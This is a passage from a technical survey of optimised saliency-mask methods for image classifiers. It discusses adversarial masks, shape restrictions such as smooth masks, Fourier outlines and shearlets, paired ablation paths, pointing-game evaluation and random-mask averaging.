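Carter and colleagues removed pixels completely and never restored them, so faint traces of those pixels cannot explain their results. Apart from its timing, their procedure is an ablation path made of all-or-nothing masks. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed on average only 9.1 per cent of an image to stay at least 90 per cent confident. For photographs of traffic lights and street signs, the sufficient pixels lay in the sky. On CIFAR-10, removing pixels one at a time and removing them in batches by gradient led to different sufficient sets, as one would expect if many routes reach the decision boundary at nearly the same distance.

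Carter and colleagues believe that these pixels are real patterns in the data. Whether or not they are right, a crossing of the boundary at 0.9 is ordinary for an optimised path, so a late crossing is weak evidence of an adversarial outlier.

### Folds or islands

Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial images are connected to genuine members of their class, which favours folds over islands. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) also found such connections in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*. Like Fawzi and colleagues, they repair a straight line between two images with the same label, but at the point with the highest loss instead of the midpoint. One repair was usually enough for pairs of ordinary photographs, but in their example with an adversarial image, the two resulting lines also needed repairs.

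Both methods keep a path inside the class by making small optimised changes to images along the way. Vrabel and colleagues changed pixels by at most 1 to 5 per cent of the image's highest pixel value, and the repaired image was nearly indistinguishable from the original. Such a change can give almost any image almost any label, so it is unsurprising that the two ends can be joined. Vrabel and colleagues even conjecture that the connections exist in untrained networks. Their existence is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned, and even weaker evidence about whether a path can connect the two ends while moving every pixel only towards the baseline.

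### An experiment that would decide

The width of the class region around an optimised path has yet to be measured. One could optimise retaining paths for several hundred photographs and, for each photograph, make a control path that removes the background first and the labelled object last. One would then measure the distance from each blend to the boundary at the same removed areas on both paths, say 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using only changes that a mask can make.

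Random directions could easily miss a thin fold, so the search would need to find the closest boundary in successive perpendicular directions, as Paiton and colleagues did around unaltered images. If the fold hypothesis is right, the region should be much narrower around the optimised path than around the control in at least a few directions. Similar widths would be evidence against the hypothesis and would suggest that masks are unstable because the optima are flat or because several regions are equally good.

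Width alone would not show whether a narrow region is adversarial, since a network might also respond to a real pattern only within narrow limits. A possible second test, from Vrabel and colleagues, is the highest loss on the straight line between two images with the same label. On GoogLeNet, this loss averaged 2.27 across 5,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and 5.82 across 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial image. The corresponding class probabilities are about 0.10 and 0.003.

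One could draw the same lines from a masked robin to photographs of other robins. This test needs the control masks, because any masked image is unlike a photograph and may face a high barrier for that reason alone. If blends from optimised paths faced barriers like those of adversarial images and the controls did not, that would be strong evidence that the optimised masks are adversarial. If the optimised blends did not face such barriers, the result would be less conclusive, because the test might miss some adversarial masks. Vrabel and colleagues used the loss along such lines to detect attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and identified 93.7 per cent of cases correctly for one sophisticated attack but only 69.8 per cent for a simple one-step attack.

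## Restricting the shape of the mask

The most common remedy for adversarial masks is to limit the shapes that the search can return. Ruling out specks and sharp edges prevents a mask from following folds of the class region that depend on them. But such a limit also excludes faithful masks with fine detail, and it can make repeated searches agree for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

### Penalties, coarse cells and jitter

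The deletion objective given earlier has only an area penalty. In practice, Fong and Vedaldi minimise a longer expression:

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(blend of the shifted photograph under M)].

Here m is the grid of 28 by 28 cells, and M is the same mask enlarged eightfold to 224 by 224 pixels and blurred with a Gaussian of width 5. The middle term sums the absolute differences between neighbouring cells, each raised to the power β. The last term is the average class score when the photograph shifts under the mask by a random τ of 0 to 3 pixels. The usual settings are λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3, with a learning rate of 0.1.

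The middle term, a total-variation penalty, discourages scattered masks. Each jump from a fully kept cell to a fully removed one adds 0.01, as much as the area penalty for 100 cells. A single removed cell has four such jumps, so removing 20 isolated cells adds 0.8, which would cancel the gain from lowering the robin's score from 0.9 to 0.1. A compact block of 4 by 5 cells has the same area but only 18 jumps, so it adds 0.18.

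With β = 3, the penalty is also smaller for soft edges. If the mask falls from 1 to 0 in k equal steps, the penalty is proportional to k · (1/k)³ = 1/k², so it is a sixteenth as large for four steps as for one. However, soft edges leave a border of partly removed cells, a kind of blend that was absent from the classifier's training data.

The coarse grid removes fine detail more directly. In the linear pixel illustration, the best 5 per cent of pixels shifted the score by 2.5. On the 28 by 28 grid, the mask must keep or remove 64 pixels together, and their shifts of plus or minus 0.001 mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.001 × √64 = 0.008 per cell. The best 5 per cent of cells average about 2.06 times that, so together they shift the score by 39.2 × 2.06 × 0.008, or about 0.65. The robin's probability then falls from 0.9 to about 0.82, and the label does not change. Doubling the width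 of the cells would halve the effect. However, real classifiers also respond to broad patterns, which a coarse grid does not cancel.

Jitter discourages masks that depend on exact alignment with details in the photograph. In the formula, the photograph moves while the mask stays in place. Where the sky is even and the baseline is grey, this shift doesn't change the blend, so jitter offers little protection against marks like those Fong and Vedaldi found in the sky.

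The fixed starting disc does not restrict the mask's final shape. But repeated runs from the same disc will tend to agree even when other starting masks would produce different final masks, so their agreement does not show stability to restarts.

### A fixed area and a speed limit

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ trade the class score against area and smoothness, and there is no natural exchange rate between these quantities. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replaced the trade-off with fixed limits. For a chosen area a, given as a share of the picture, they look for

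m_a = argmax f_c(x_m) over smooth masks that keep exactly the share a.

They repeat the search for several mask areas and report the smallest mask whose score reaches a threshold, which they set to the score of the whole photograph. They call this mask extremal because no smaller mask should reach the threshold. This claim holds only within the chosen family of smooth masks, and only if each search finds the true optimum, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Their standard areas are also far apart (5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent), so when they report a mask at 20 per cent, one at 12 per cent might also reach the threshold.

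Fong and colleagues enforce the area by sorting the mask values from lowest to highest and comparing them with a list of zeros followed by the required number of ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a mask has four cells with values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and should keep half the area. The sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 1 and 1. The penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. The gradient pushes the two higher values towards 1 and the two lower ones towards 0, so the penalty both sets the area and discourages half-removed cells.

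Smoothness comes from the way the search builds the mask. Ordinary blurring averages each cell with its neighbours, so a single cell at 1 ends up well below 1. Fong and colleagues use a maximum instead:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v).

The search adjusts an underlying mask m̄, and the value of the final mask m at u is the maximum of k(u − v) · m̄(v) over all cells v. The function k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and decays with distance, so a cell set to 1 in m̄ stays at 1 in m, and the values around it fall gradually. They prove that if k never changes by more than K per unit of distance, neither does m. Each product stays within this limit because m̄(v) is at most 1, and the maximum of several quantities cannot change faster than the fastest of them.

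If K is 0.05 per pixel, the mask takes at least 20 pixels to go from fully kept to fully removed, so no mask in this family can contain a one-pixel line at full strength on a removed background, however much that line would raise the score. The exact maximum passes its gradient to only one cell at a time, so the search uses a softened version between the maximum and the average, which the proof does not cover.

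Fong and colleagues say their constraints let them "remove all tunable hyper-parameters" from the optimisation. Sagemüller and Verdier reply in a footnote that the examples still rely on "no fewer than 5 hard-coded number constants". At least five are easy to find. The area penalty starts with a weight of 300 and doubles one third and two thirds of the way through the 1,600 steps. The softened maximum has a temperature of about 1/20, the optimiser has a momentum of 0.9, and the bump has a fixed shape.

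Some of these constants probably matter little. Once the area penalty is strong enough, its exact weight should hardly affect the mask, which is the purpose of a hard constraint. But the reply is right about the width of the bump, which determines the smallest detail the mask can show and how much adversarial structure gets through. The areas are also a choice. For the pointing game, Fong and colleagues used smaller areas on COCO than on VOC because COCO's objects are smaller.

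With ResNet-50, the method scored 88.9 per cent on VOC and 56.5 on COCO, slightly below Grad-CAM's 90.4 and 57.3. These are averages over three runs, but Fong and colleagues do not report how much the masks differed between runs. They call the improvement in stability over the 2017 method obvious, based on side-by-side example pictures.

They also report that for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation photographs, the score never fell as the area grew towards the extremal one. Part of this result follows from the design of the test, because when the extremal area is 10 per cent, only one of the standard areas is smaller and there is nothing to compare.

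### A single outline

*Extremal Contours* takes the restriction much further. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, optimise an outline instead of a grid. The outline has a centre and, for each angle θ around it, a radius

r(θ) = r₀ + Re Σ_k w_k e^{ikθ}, for k from 1 to K,

apart from a rescaling that keeps the radius within bounds. The first term gives a circle. Each further term adds a wave with k crests around the circle, and the complex number w_k sets its height and position. The centre takes two numbers, r₀ one and the waves 2K. With K = 5, as in the main experiments, the search adjusts 13 numbers instead of 784.

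A pixel at distance ρ from the centre gets the mask value

m = 1 / (1 + exp(s · (ρ − r(θ)))),

which is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside it. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would keep the outside.) The sharpness s rises from 1 to 100 during the search. Early on, the soft edge reaches across much of the picture, so the gradient can pull a badly placed circle towards the evidence.

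In the linear illustration, such a mask can hardly exploit cancellation. If the outline could only choose among 20 regions, each covering 5 per cent of the picture, the best one would shift the score by about 0.09, compared with 0.65 for coarse cells. An outline that can also slide and bend will shift it somewhat more, but it cannot single out thousands of favourable pixels because only 13 numbers define its shape and position.

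The objective compares embeddings instead of using the class score. An embedding is the list of numbers the network computes before choosing a label. The original photograph's embedding should be similar to that of a blend that keeps only the inside of the outline, and dissimilar to that of a blend that removes the inside. Two further terms penalise the area and the waves, with a weight of k² on the k-th wave. The resulting mask shows which part of the picture preserves the network's overall representation, and this part may include things that have no bearing on the label "robin".

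To test stability to the starting position, Karimzadeh and colleagues began the search from nine centres spread over a picture. All nine outlines ended on the same object, with slightly different edges. They show the outlines in a figure but report no agreement score and no equivalent test for a pixel mask, so they do not quantify the "improved run-to-run consistency" claimed in the abstract. They also acknowledge that distant starts are more likely to get stuck, particularly on irregular objects.

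They compared the outlines with the smooth pixel masks of Fong and colleagues on 100 photographs each from ImageNet and COCO. The table gives the share of each map's positive values that lies inside the labelled object, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. DINO is a network trained without labels.

| Photographs and network | Outline | Smooth pixel mask |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.779 (0.706 to 0.852) | 0.806 (0.738 to 0.874) |
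| ImageNet, DINO | 0.814 (0.745 to 0.883) | 0.758 (0.683 to 0.833) |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.602 (0.537 to 0.666) | 0.514 (0.443 to 0.585) |
| COCO, DINO | 0.652 (0.586 to 0.718) | 0.538 (0.469 to 0.608) |

The outlines do better in three of the four rows. The intervals overlap in all four rows, but this does not rule out a real difference, because both methods were applied to the same photographs. The measure also favours the outlines because they are compact, like most labelled objects.

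The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, outlines score 0.050 on faithfulness and smooth pixel masks score 0.091. For DINO, the main table lists 0.045 for outlines and −0.052 for smooth masks, but the appendix lists −0.033 and 0.010 for what should be the same comparison. The appendix's interval for outlines runs from −0.118 to 0.051, so the claim that outlines keep a positive score on DINO has little support.

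A single outline of this kind is star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the centre to any point in the region stays inside the region. It cannot mark a ring without the middle or follow a deep bend, and it has to include whatever lies between two separate pieces of evidence. The search can combine several outlines, but someone has to choose the number beforehand. Karimzadeh and colleagues report that even several outlines capture elongated objects poorly, and they show an example in which four fail. If a classifier relies on scattered pixels, as Carter and colleagues argue, no small set of outlines could reveal it.

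### Limits on the classifier's response

Three other methods leave the mask free to contain fine detail and restrict something else.

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, do not use a mask or a baseline. They search for a small change to the photograph that alters the label, as in an ordinary attack, and add a penalty on how much the activity in selected inner layers changes:

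(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖².

M is the margin by which the original class leads, T is a negative target for it (−2 in their experiments), and h_l is the activity in layer l. The penalty excludes changes that start small and grow enormously from layer to layer. Elliott and colleagues think this growth is why attacks do not concentrate on the object. The saliency map is the size of the change at each pixel, after blurring.

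Elliott and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of the map for each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs and counted a miss when it overlapped the labelled box by less than half. The error fell from 46 per cent without the penalty to 43 per cent with it, and multiplying the map by the image gradient reduced it to 41 per cent. The gain is real but modest, and they chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 photographs, which seem to be part of the 2,000 used to measure the error.

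The gradient filter of Wagner and colleagues, described earlier, keeps the blend from activating any inner unit more strongly than the photograph did. They apply it only when computing gradients, because clipping the activations themselves would change the classifier they want to explain. If a unit is outside its permitted range, the filter passes no gradient through it. This stops the search from pushing the unit further out, but it also blocks the gradient that would bring it back, so the limit is approximate.

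Their masks had a deletion score of 0.064 on ResNet50, compared with 0.108 for the best of four coarser methods. But the search directly optimises deletion, and an adversarial deletion mask would also score very well. *HyenaPixel* applies the filter but also adds noise to the input and normalises the gradient, so its masks are weak evidence of how well the filter works alone.

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShearletX, a method whose mask keeps or removes shearlets instead of pixels. Shearlets are small elongated ripples of many sizes, positions and orientations, and ShearletX first writes the photograph as a sum of them. One penalty limits how many shearlets remain, and another limits the total brightness of the resulting picture.

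Kolek and colleagues prove that, in idealised images with unlimited resolution, a shearlet mask cannot create an edge, although a pixel mask can. Where an image has no edge, the strengths of its ripples shrink extremely fast as the ripples get finer. An edge would require them to shrink more slowly, but the shearlet mask only multiplies them by bounded numbers, which cannot slow the decline.

The theorem covers the explanation that people see, which leaves out the removed ripples. During the search, the classifier sees random noise in their place, and that noise can add edges of its own. Digital images also have a finest scale, so the result holds only approximately for them. To check how well it holds, Kolek and colleagues define a hallucination score:

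number of edge pixels in the explanation but not in the photograph / number of edge pixels in the photograph.

On 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, pixel masks without smoothing had extremely high hallucination scores, and one mask created the shape of a barn that was not in the photograph. Smooth pixel masks scored almost zero. ShearletX scored a little higher than smooth masks on average, but its worst scores were far lower than those of the unsmoothed masks.

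A second score divides the share of the class probability that an explanation retains by the share of the image's information it retains. ShearletX scored higher than the smooth masks, but the unsmoothed masks scored highest in one version. The score is therefore of little use without a separate check for artefacts.

A low hallucination score rules out one common kind of adversarial mask, but a mask can also mislead by weakening edges in the original image or changing colours. Kolek and colleagues note that ShearletX may distort colours that do not matter to the classifier. ShearletX is also about five times slower than smooth pixel masks.

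### What smoothing hides

In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child, and the network still recognised the harp. A smooth mask would have kept both, because the strings and the child occupy nearly the same part of the image, so it could not have shown whether the network could recognise the harp without the child.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that their masks failed on very small objects, and attributed this to the area and smoothness penalties. In their COCO pointing game, sliding a soft blurred disc over the picture and recording the drop in score did better than the optimised masks (45.4 against 37.5 per cent).

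Wagner and colleagues used their unsmoothed masks to find signs of diabetic eye disease in 89 photographs of the retina, and compared the results with an earlier method based on coarse activation maps. When a detection had to overlap the experts' markings by at least half, the fine masks found small red dots in 86 per cent of the images that had them, against 50 per cent for the coarse maps. For haemorrhages, which are usually larger, the coarse maps did better, with 97.2 per cent against 90.5. The best level of detail appears to depend on the size of the evidence, which the user often does not know in advance.

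Strong smoothing can also move the mask. Sagemüller and Verdier blur every mask on an ablation path after each step of the search. For a photograph of a dog, weak blurring gave a scattered mask, while strong blurring pushed the mask into a corner of the picture. It still covered enough of the dog's head for the classifier to keep the label, but its highest point lay in front of the nose.

Their explanation is that three quarters of the slope around a spot in the corner falls outside the picture, where it doesn't count. A full disc of radius r in the middle has an outline of length 2πr. A quarter disc of the same area in the corner has radius 2r, and its curved edge has length πr. Moving the kept region into the corner therefore halves the total variation without changing the kept area. Sagemüller and Verdier did not penalise total variation directly, so this is an interpretation of what the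 blurring does, but it is consistent with where the mask ended up.

Their pointing-game results suggest that the dog is not an isolated case. They optimised paths that should keep the label while their opposites destroy it, and tested them on 100 photographs from VOC. The paths scored 73.8 per cent with a blur of 2 pixels but only 52.4 per cent with 7 pixels, well below the 71.4 per cent for always pointing at the centre. Suppressing the heatmap near the borders raised the 7-pixel score to 76.4 per cent.

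The last figure should be read with caution. Suppressing the borders corrects one bias but introduces another, because it favours the centre, where most of the subjects are, and part of the gain may come from that. Sagemüller and Verdier see no way to know beforehand how much smoothing a photograph needs, but they suggest a way to choose the blur width from the path scores.

### Agreement that comes from the restriction

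Restricted masks overlap more than unrestricted ones even when neither depends on the classifier. Two random scattered masks that each cover a quarter of a picture have an average overlap of about 0.14. For two squares of the same area, placed at random entirely inside the picture, the average is about 0.32. An overlap of 0.32 is therefore no evidence of stability for compact masks, although it would be well above chance for scattered ones.

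A restriction can also break a tie between two masks that lower the classifier's score equally. In the earlier deletion example, removing either the robin's breast or its beak destroys the score. Suppose the breast fills a block of 3 by 3 cells and the beak a strip of 1 by 9. Their areas are equal, but the block has 12 jumps around it and the strip has 20. With Fong and Vedaldi's weight of 0.01, the penalties for sharp-edged masks are 0.12 and 0.20, so the best mask always removes the breast. Searches that used to disagree may now agree completely, although the classifier depends on the beak as much as before.

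Some evidence shows that restricted masks still depend on the classifier. When Fong and colleagues replaced the weights of VGG16 with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, the masks changed visibly. Fong and Vedaldi made masks for ordinary photographs and for adversarial versions that look the same to people. A second network, trained to tell the two kinds of mask apart, was right 93.6 per cent of the time. The coarse grid and smoothness penalty had evidently not erased the difference in what the classifier responded to.

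The nine outlines of Karimzadeh and colleagues can be interpreted in the same way. The shape restriction would not move nine distant circles to the same object, so the outlines' shared position must come largely from the network. But the restriction would produce round outlines on any photograph, so their shared roundness need not come from the network.

A stability figure for restricted masks therefore needs a control. One could run the same search on the same photographs with a randomly weighted network, and also compare masks made for different photographs. If two restarts on the robin overlap by 0.8 and masks for unrelated photographs overlap by 0.7, most of the agreement comes from the restriction. If unrelated masks overlap by only 0.3, much more of the agreement depends on the photograph and the classifier. Neither comparison would show whether the restriction had decided between regions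 that affect the classifier's output equally. Changing the cell size or the smoothness weight can reveal such ties, because the mask may then move to a different part of the bird.

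## Optimising a pair of paths on both sides of the boundary

Smoothing limits what a mask can look like, regardless of where the decision boundary lies. Sagemüller and Verdier add a remedy that uses the boundary. They optimise two ablation paths together, one that stays in the original class as long as possible and one that leaves it as early as possible. A penalty keeps the paths close to each other, which reduces the influence of boundary quirks that help only one of them.

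### The combined score

Call the retaining path φ_R and the dissipating path φ_D. With P for the average class score along a path, the search should make P(φ_R) high and P(φ_D) low. The combined score is

S = P(φ_R) − P(φ_D) − λ · dist(φ_R, φ_D),

where dist measures how far apart the two paths are and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search maximises S, so the distance needs a minus sign. With a plus sign, the search would gain by driving the paths apart.

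For the simplified classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, P is the time at which a path crosses the boundary. If the retaining path leaves the "robin" region at 0.70 and the dissipating path at 0.30, the first two terms give 0.40. Between those times, the two masks remove the same area but get different labels, so the amount removed cannot explain the difference.

If λ is zero, the two searches are independent and each can find its own outlier. If λ is very large, the paths merge and the map is blank.

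### The difference from a single mask scored twice

Other researchers had already combined preservation and deletion in a single mask. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, distinguish the smallest region that is enough for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. For a photograph of a seal, the sufficient region included parts of the face with whiskers. People would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier was over 90 per cent confident. The region whose removal prevented the classification was much larger. Dabkowski and Gal wanted one region that does well on both counts, and Fong and colleagues express this aim as a hybrid objective to maximise:

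f_c(x_m) − f_c(x_{1−m}).

The second term helps against adversarial masks. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that I-GOS, which optimises deletion alone, tended to find masks that broke the important features without covering them, especially at high resolution. Its successor, iGOS++, also scores the image that keeps only the marked region, and the insertion score rose from 59 to 72 per cent on fine grids. Some of that gain comes from directly optimising what the insertion score measures.

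In the hybrid objective, one image shows the photograph wherever the other shows the baseline, and the two usually keep different amounts of the photograph. A mask could therefore preserve the label in the first image with one odd pattern and destroy it in the second with another, as long as both patterns fit in the same region. The paired paths compare two similar images with equal removed areas, so the small part where they differ must account for the change of label.

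However, the pair can be less stable than the hybrid mask when several regions are each enough for the label. Suppose this is true of a robin's breast and beak, and the two have the same area. The hybrid mask has to mark both, since its opposite would otherwise still show a robin. The pair can do equally well by removing the beak first on both paths. The dissipating path then removes the breast while the retaining path removes sky, so the difference between them marks only the breast. Removing the breast first gives the same score but marks only the beak.

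### Why an outlier has to serve both paths

In the earlier illustration, the regular route left the class at time 0.70, and the 100 outliers left at times scattered around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A retaining path on its own took the regular route only about one time in ten.

Now suppose we add a dissipating path that must stay close to the retaining one. It leaves the class at 0.30 along the regular route, and at times scattered around 0.40 along the outliers, again with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we ignore the small distance penalty, the regular route scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and the outliers average 0.20. If the outliers' two crossing times are independent, the standard deviation of their scores is 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, and the best of the 100 averages about 0.38. The regular route then has the highest score about 79 per cent of the time, because an outlier that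 is unusually good for one path is usually mediocre for the other.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. If every outlier that helps the retaining path helps the dissipating path equally, the regular route wins only about one time in ten, as before. An outlier might help both paths because a thin fold of the "robin" region has another class right beside it, so the dissipating path could run alongside the fold while the retaining path runs inside it. Nobody has measured how often real folds allow this. The pair should therefore help most against outliers that start deep inside the class region, where the dissipating path can't leave early without moving away from the retaining path.

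### The algorithm

The search starts from the even fade described earlier, represents each path by about 20 masks, and repeats six operations:

1. Run the classifier on each blend and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the mask values. Move the retaining path in the direction that raises the score and the dissipating path in the direction that lowers it.
2. Blur every mask.
3. Push the mask values towards 0 or 1, so that the blends contain fewer half-removed parts.
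4. Pinch the paths, which means pulling them towards each other. If the removed shares at one pixel are 0.2 and 0.8 and this step closes a tenth of the gap, they become 0.23 and 0.77.
5. Restore monotonicity, so that no path restores what it has removed. If a pixel's removed share runs 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 over time, it becomes 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6.
6. Rescale time, so that the removed area again equals t. If the mask at t = 0.45 now removes half the picture, it becomes the mask for t = 0.5.

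The last two operations have to come in this order. Rescaling needs a removed area that never falls along the path, which monotonicity guarantees.

Blurring and pushing together tend to remove specks. A Gaussian blur of width σ reduces the value at the centre of a disc of radius r from 1 to 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²), which is below one half if r is less than about 1.18σ. With σ = 5 pixels, a disc with a radius of less than about 6 pixels falls below one half everywhere, and the push then moves it further towards 0. The disc can survive only if the gradient rebuilds it at every step.

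### What the difference between the paths shows

The saliency map is the average difference between the two paths:

s(u) = ∫₀¹ (φ_D(t,u) − φ_R(t,u)) dt.

For a pixel that each path removes all at once, s(u) is the delay between the two removals. If the dissipating path removes the robin's breast at 0.1 and the retaining path removes it at 0.9, the breast gets a value of 0.8. The values across the picture add up to zero because both paths always remove the same area.

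This average approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, its normal. Let d = φ_D − φ_R be the difference at one time, and let g be the gradient of the class score with respect to the mask values. For a small d, the retaining blend scores higher than the dissipating one by about −g·d. For a given length of d, this gap is largest when d points opposite to g. Gradients are perpendicular to surfaces of equal score, and if two classes share nearly all the probability, the surface with a score of one half is the decision boundary.

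The result is a normal restricted to changes that a mask can make. The fixed area removes any part of g that would raise or lower all mask values together. Blurring smooths the normal, and the integral averages normals from different places along the boundary.

A normal to the boundary also does not guarantee a meaningful explanation, because the shortest adversarial change runs along a normal too. Suppose two masks for a CIFAR-10 image differ by only 0.02 in every value, and the image differs from its baseline by 0.25 at a typical pixel. The two blends are then about 0.25 × 0.02 × √3,072 = 0.28 apart. Paiton and colleagues found that an optimised change of length 0.25 altered the label of nearly every image on an ordinary ResNet-50. Their changes were less constrained than those a mask can make, but the distance penalty favours small differences that change the label. The blur and the push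 towards 0 or 1 are therefore at least as necessary for the pair as for a single path.

Sagemüller and Verdier observe that several existing saliency methods are edge cases of a search for a path. The first gradient step gives an example. If both paths start from the even fade and move by γ times the gradient in opposite directions, their average difference before blurring is

2γ · ∫₀¹ (x0(u) − x1(u)) · ∂f_c/∂x(u) dt,

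which is the Integrated Gradients map multiplied by 2γ. Everything after that step moves the result away from a plain gradient map and towards an optimised mask.

### The pointing game

Sagemüller and Verdier evaluate their maps with the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Each class present in a photograph gets its own map, which counts as a hit if its highest point lies on a labelled object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

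Zhang and colleagues added the tolerance to compare very coarse maps fairly with finer ones. The tolerance makes small objects much easier to hit. A box 20 pixels on a side, for example, grows from 400 to 2,500 square pixels.

The game is trivial when one large object dominates the photograph, so it also has a difficult subset, made up of cases in which the objects of the class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Scores are usually written with the overall result first, so 48.3/34.8 means 48.3 per cent on all cases and 34.8 per cent on the difficult ones.

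The pointing game counts only a map's highest point, so a map that peaks on the robin but also marks the entire fence scores a hit. *CAMERAS* (2021) criticises this disregard for precision and suggests that the crude maps of earlier methods influenced the game's design.

The labels also come from people. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (2021) points out the assumption that a good map overlaps the box an annotator drew. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues show, the map pointed at a tap, which they attribute to taps and sinks often appearing together. If the network does recognise sinks by their taps, that map is faithful but still counts as a miss in the pointing game. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) therefore pairs the game with a second test, which measures only whether the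 marked regions matter to the classifier.

A high score in the pointing game can also mislead, because objects are usually the most eye-catching parts of a photograph and a map that merely follows strong edges will often point at one. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with the game, was not always reliable despite its high score.

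The game does not measure repeatability either. If one search marks the robin's breast and the next marks its beak, both score a hit.

### Results on COCO

Sagemüller and Verdier tested several variants of their method with ResNet-50 on the first 100 COCO photographs, then ran the more promising ones on 1,000. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Photographs | Method | All | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
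| 100 | Single retaining path | 30.2 | 23.2 |
| 100 | Pair of paths | 48.3 | 34.8 |
| 100 | Grad-CAM | 48.9 | 35.2 |
| 1,000 | Best path variant | 49.3 | 41.0 |
| 1,000 | Grad-CAM | 57.1 | 49.2 |

The pair scored 18 points higher than the single path on the same photographs. With 100 independent hits and misses, the standard error of a score near 50 per cent is 5 points. The real uncertainty is harder to calculate, since one photograph can contain several classes and a rare class counts as much as a common one, but a gap of 18 points is unlikely to be chance. The cause is less clear, because the pair adds a second objective, ties the paths together and takes their difference, and these two scores cannot separate the three effects.

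Grad-CAM and the paths appeared to tie on the first 100 photographs, but Grad-CAM led by about 8 points on both measures in the larger test. Its score rose from 48.9 to 57.1, close to the 57.3 that Fong and colleagues report for the full COCO validation set, so the first 100 photographs were probably harder than average. Choosing the variants on those photographs also favoured the paths, because the best of several variants scores well partly by luck. The larger test is more reliable, and it shows that the paths locate objects clearly less well than Grad-CAM, which needs much less computation.

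These scores provide little evidence of whether the method met its original aim, which was to stop small irregularities in the boundary from determining the mask. Because the search starts from a fixed path, rerunning it does not test stability. A stability test would require slightly changing the starting path or the photograph, or retraining the network, and then comparing the maps from single paths with those from pairs under the same blur.

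### Choosing the blur from the scores

The path scores themselves may help set the blur width. With weak smoothing, some pairs on the 100 COCO photographs formed a separate group with very high scores. This group vanished when Sagemüller and Verdier widened the blur to 5 pixels. Pointing accuracy peaked at 7 pixels.

The high scores are suspicious because they depend on regions with very little room for an object. With the 0-or-1 classifier, a pair might score 0.95 before the distance penalty because the picture loses its label when 2 per cent is removed and keeps it when only 3 per cent is left. A region that small can occasionally decide the label, but a whole group of such photographs suggests that the searches have found outliers.

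The blur width can therefore be chosen without labelled objects, by increasing it until the high group disappears. On COCO this rule would have chosen 5 pixels, slightly less than the width with the best pointing accuracy. That is encouraging, but the result comes from one network and 100 photographs, and smooth maps may score better in the pointing game for reasons unrelated to outliers.

The rule can fail if nearly every photograph has an outlier, because almost all scores will then be high and there will be no second group. It can also fail if some photographs contain small but decisive objects, because those photographs' high scores may disappear only when the blur is wide enough to hide the objects. The rule also requires a collection of photographs, so it cannot set the blur for a single photograph of a robin.

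A blur width of 7 pixels did best on COCO, but on VOC photographs it pushed the masks of single paths into the corners. This failure may not show in the distribution of scores, because a mask in the corner can still keep the label. A user would have to look at the maps, or check how often their highest points lie near the border.

One could also run the pair search for a class that is absent from the photograph, as Wagner and colleagues did with single masks. If the retaining path can still produce a convincing limousine from a picture of a lizard, the blur is too narrow. This check works on a single photograph and needs no drawn boxes, only reasonable confidence that the class is absent.

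### Cost and remaining instability

One path takes about 50 steps of 20 evaluations, or around 1,000 runs of the classifier, each with a backward pass. A pair takes about 2,000 runs if the search samples both paths equally finely. Grad-CAM needs one run. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues need 1,600 steps for each area, or 6,400 for the four areas they used in the pointing game, so a pair does not need an unusual amount of computation for an optimised mask. Testing six blur widths on 100 photographs to choose the blur would take about 1.2 million more runs.

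In return, the user gets a mask for every removed area and can check the label on both sides of the boundary. Sagemüller and Verdier consider being able to validate an explanation this way one of the method's main advantages. A single heatmap does not show where the label changed.

The paper acknowledges that optimising a pair of paths does not remove all instability. The problem remains ill-conditioned, and the result still depends on the smoothing and the baseline. A second path cannot correct for the choice of baseline, because both paths end at it.

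## Averaging over many masks, and the guarantees it allows

A search for a pair of paths returns the best pair it can find, so one unusual classifier response can still determine the result. Averaging over many masks gives each response only a small weight. Averages are also easier to analyse than optima, and researchers have proved limits on how much some averages can change.

### Random masks instead of a search

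Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explain a classification without searching for a mask at all. They cover the photograph with thousands of random masks, record the class score for each blend, and average the masks with the scores as weights. The value of pixel u is

S(u) = (1/(pN)) · Σ_i f_c(x_{m_i}) · m_i(u),

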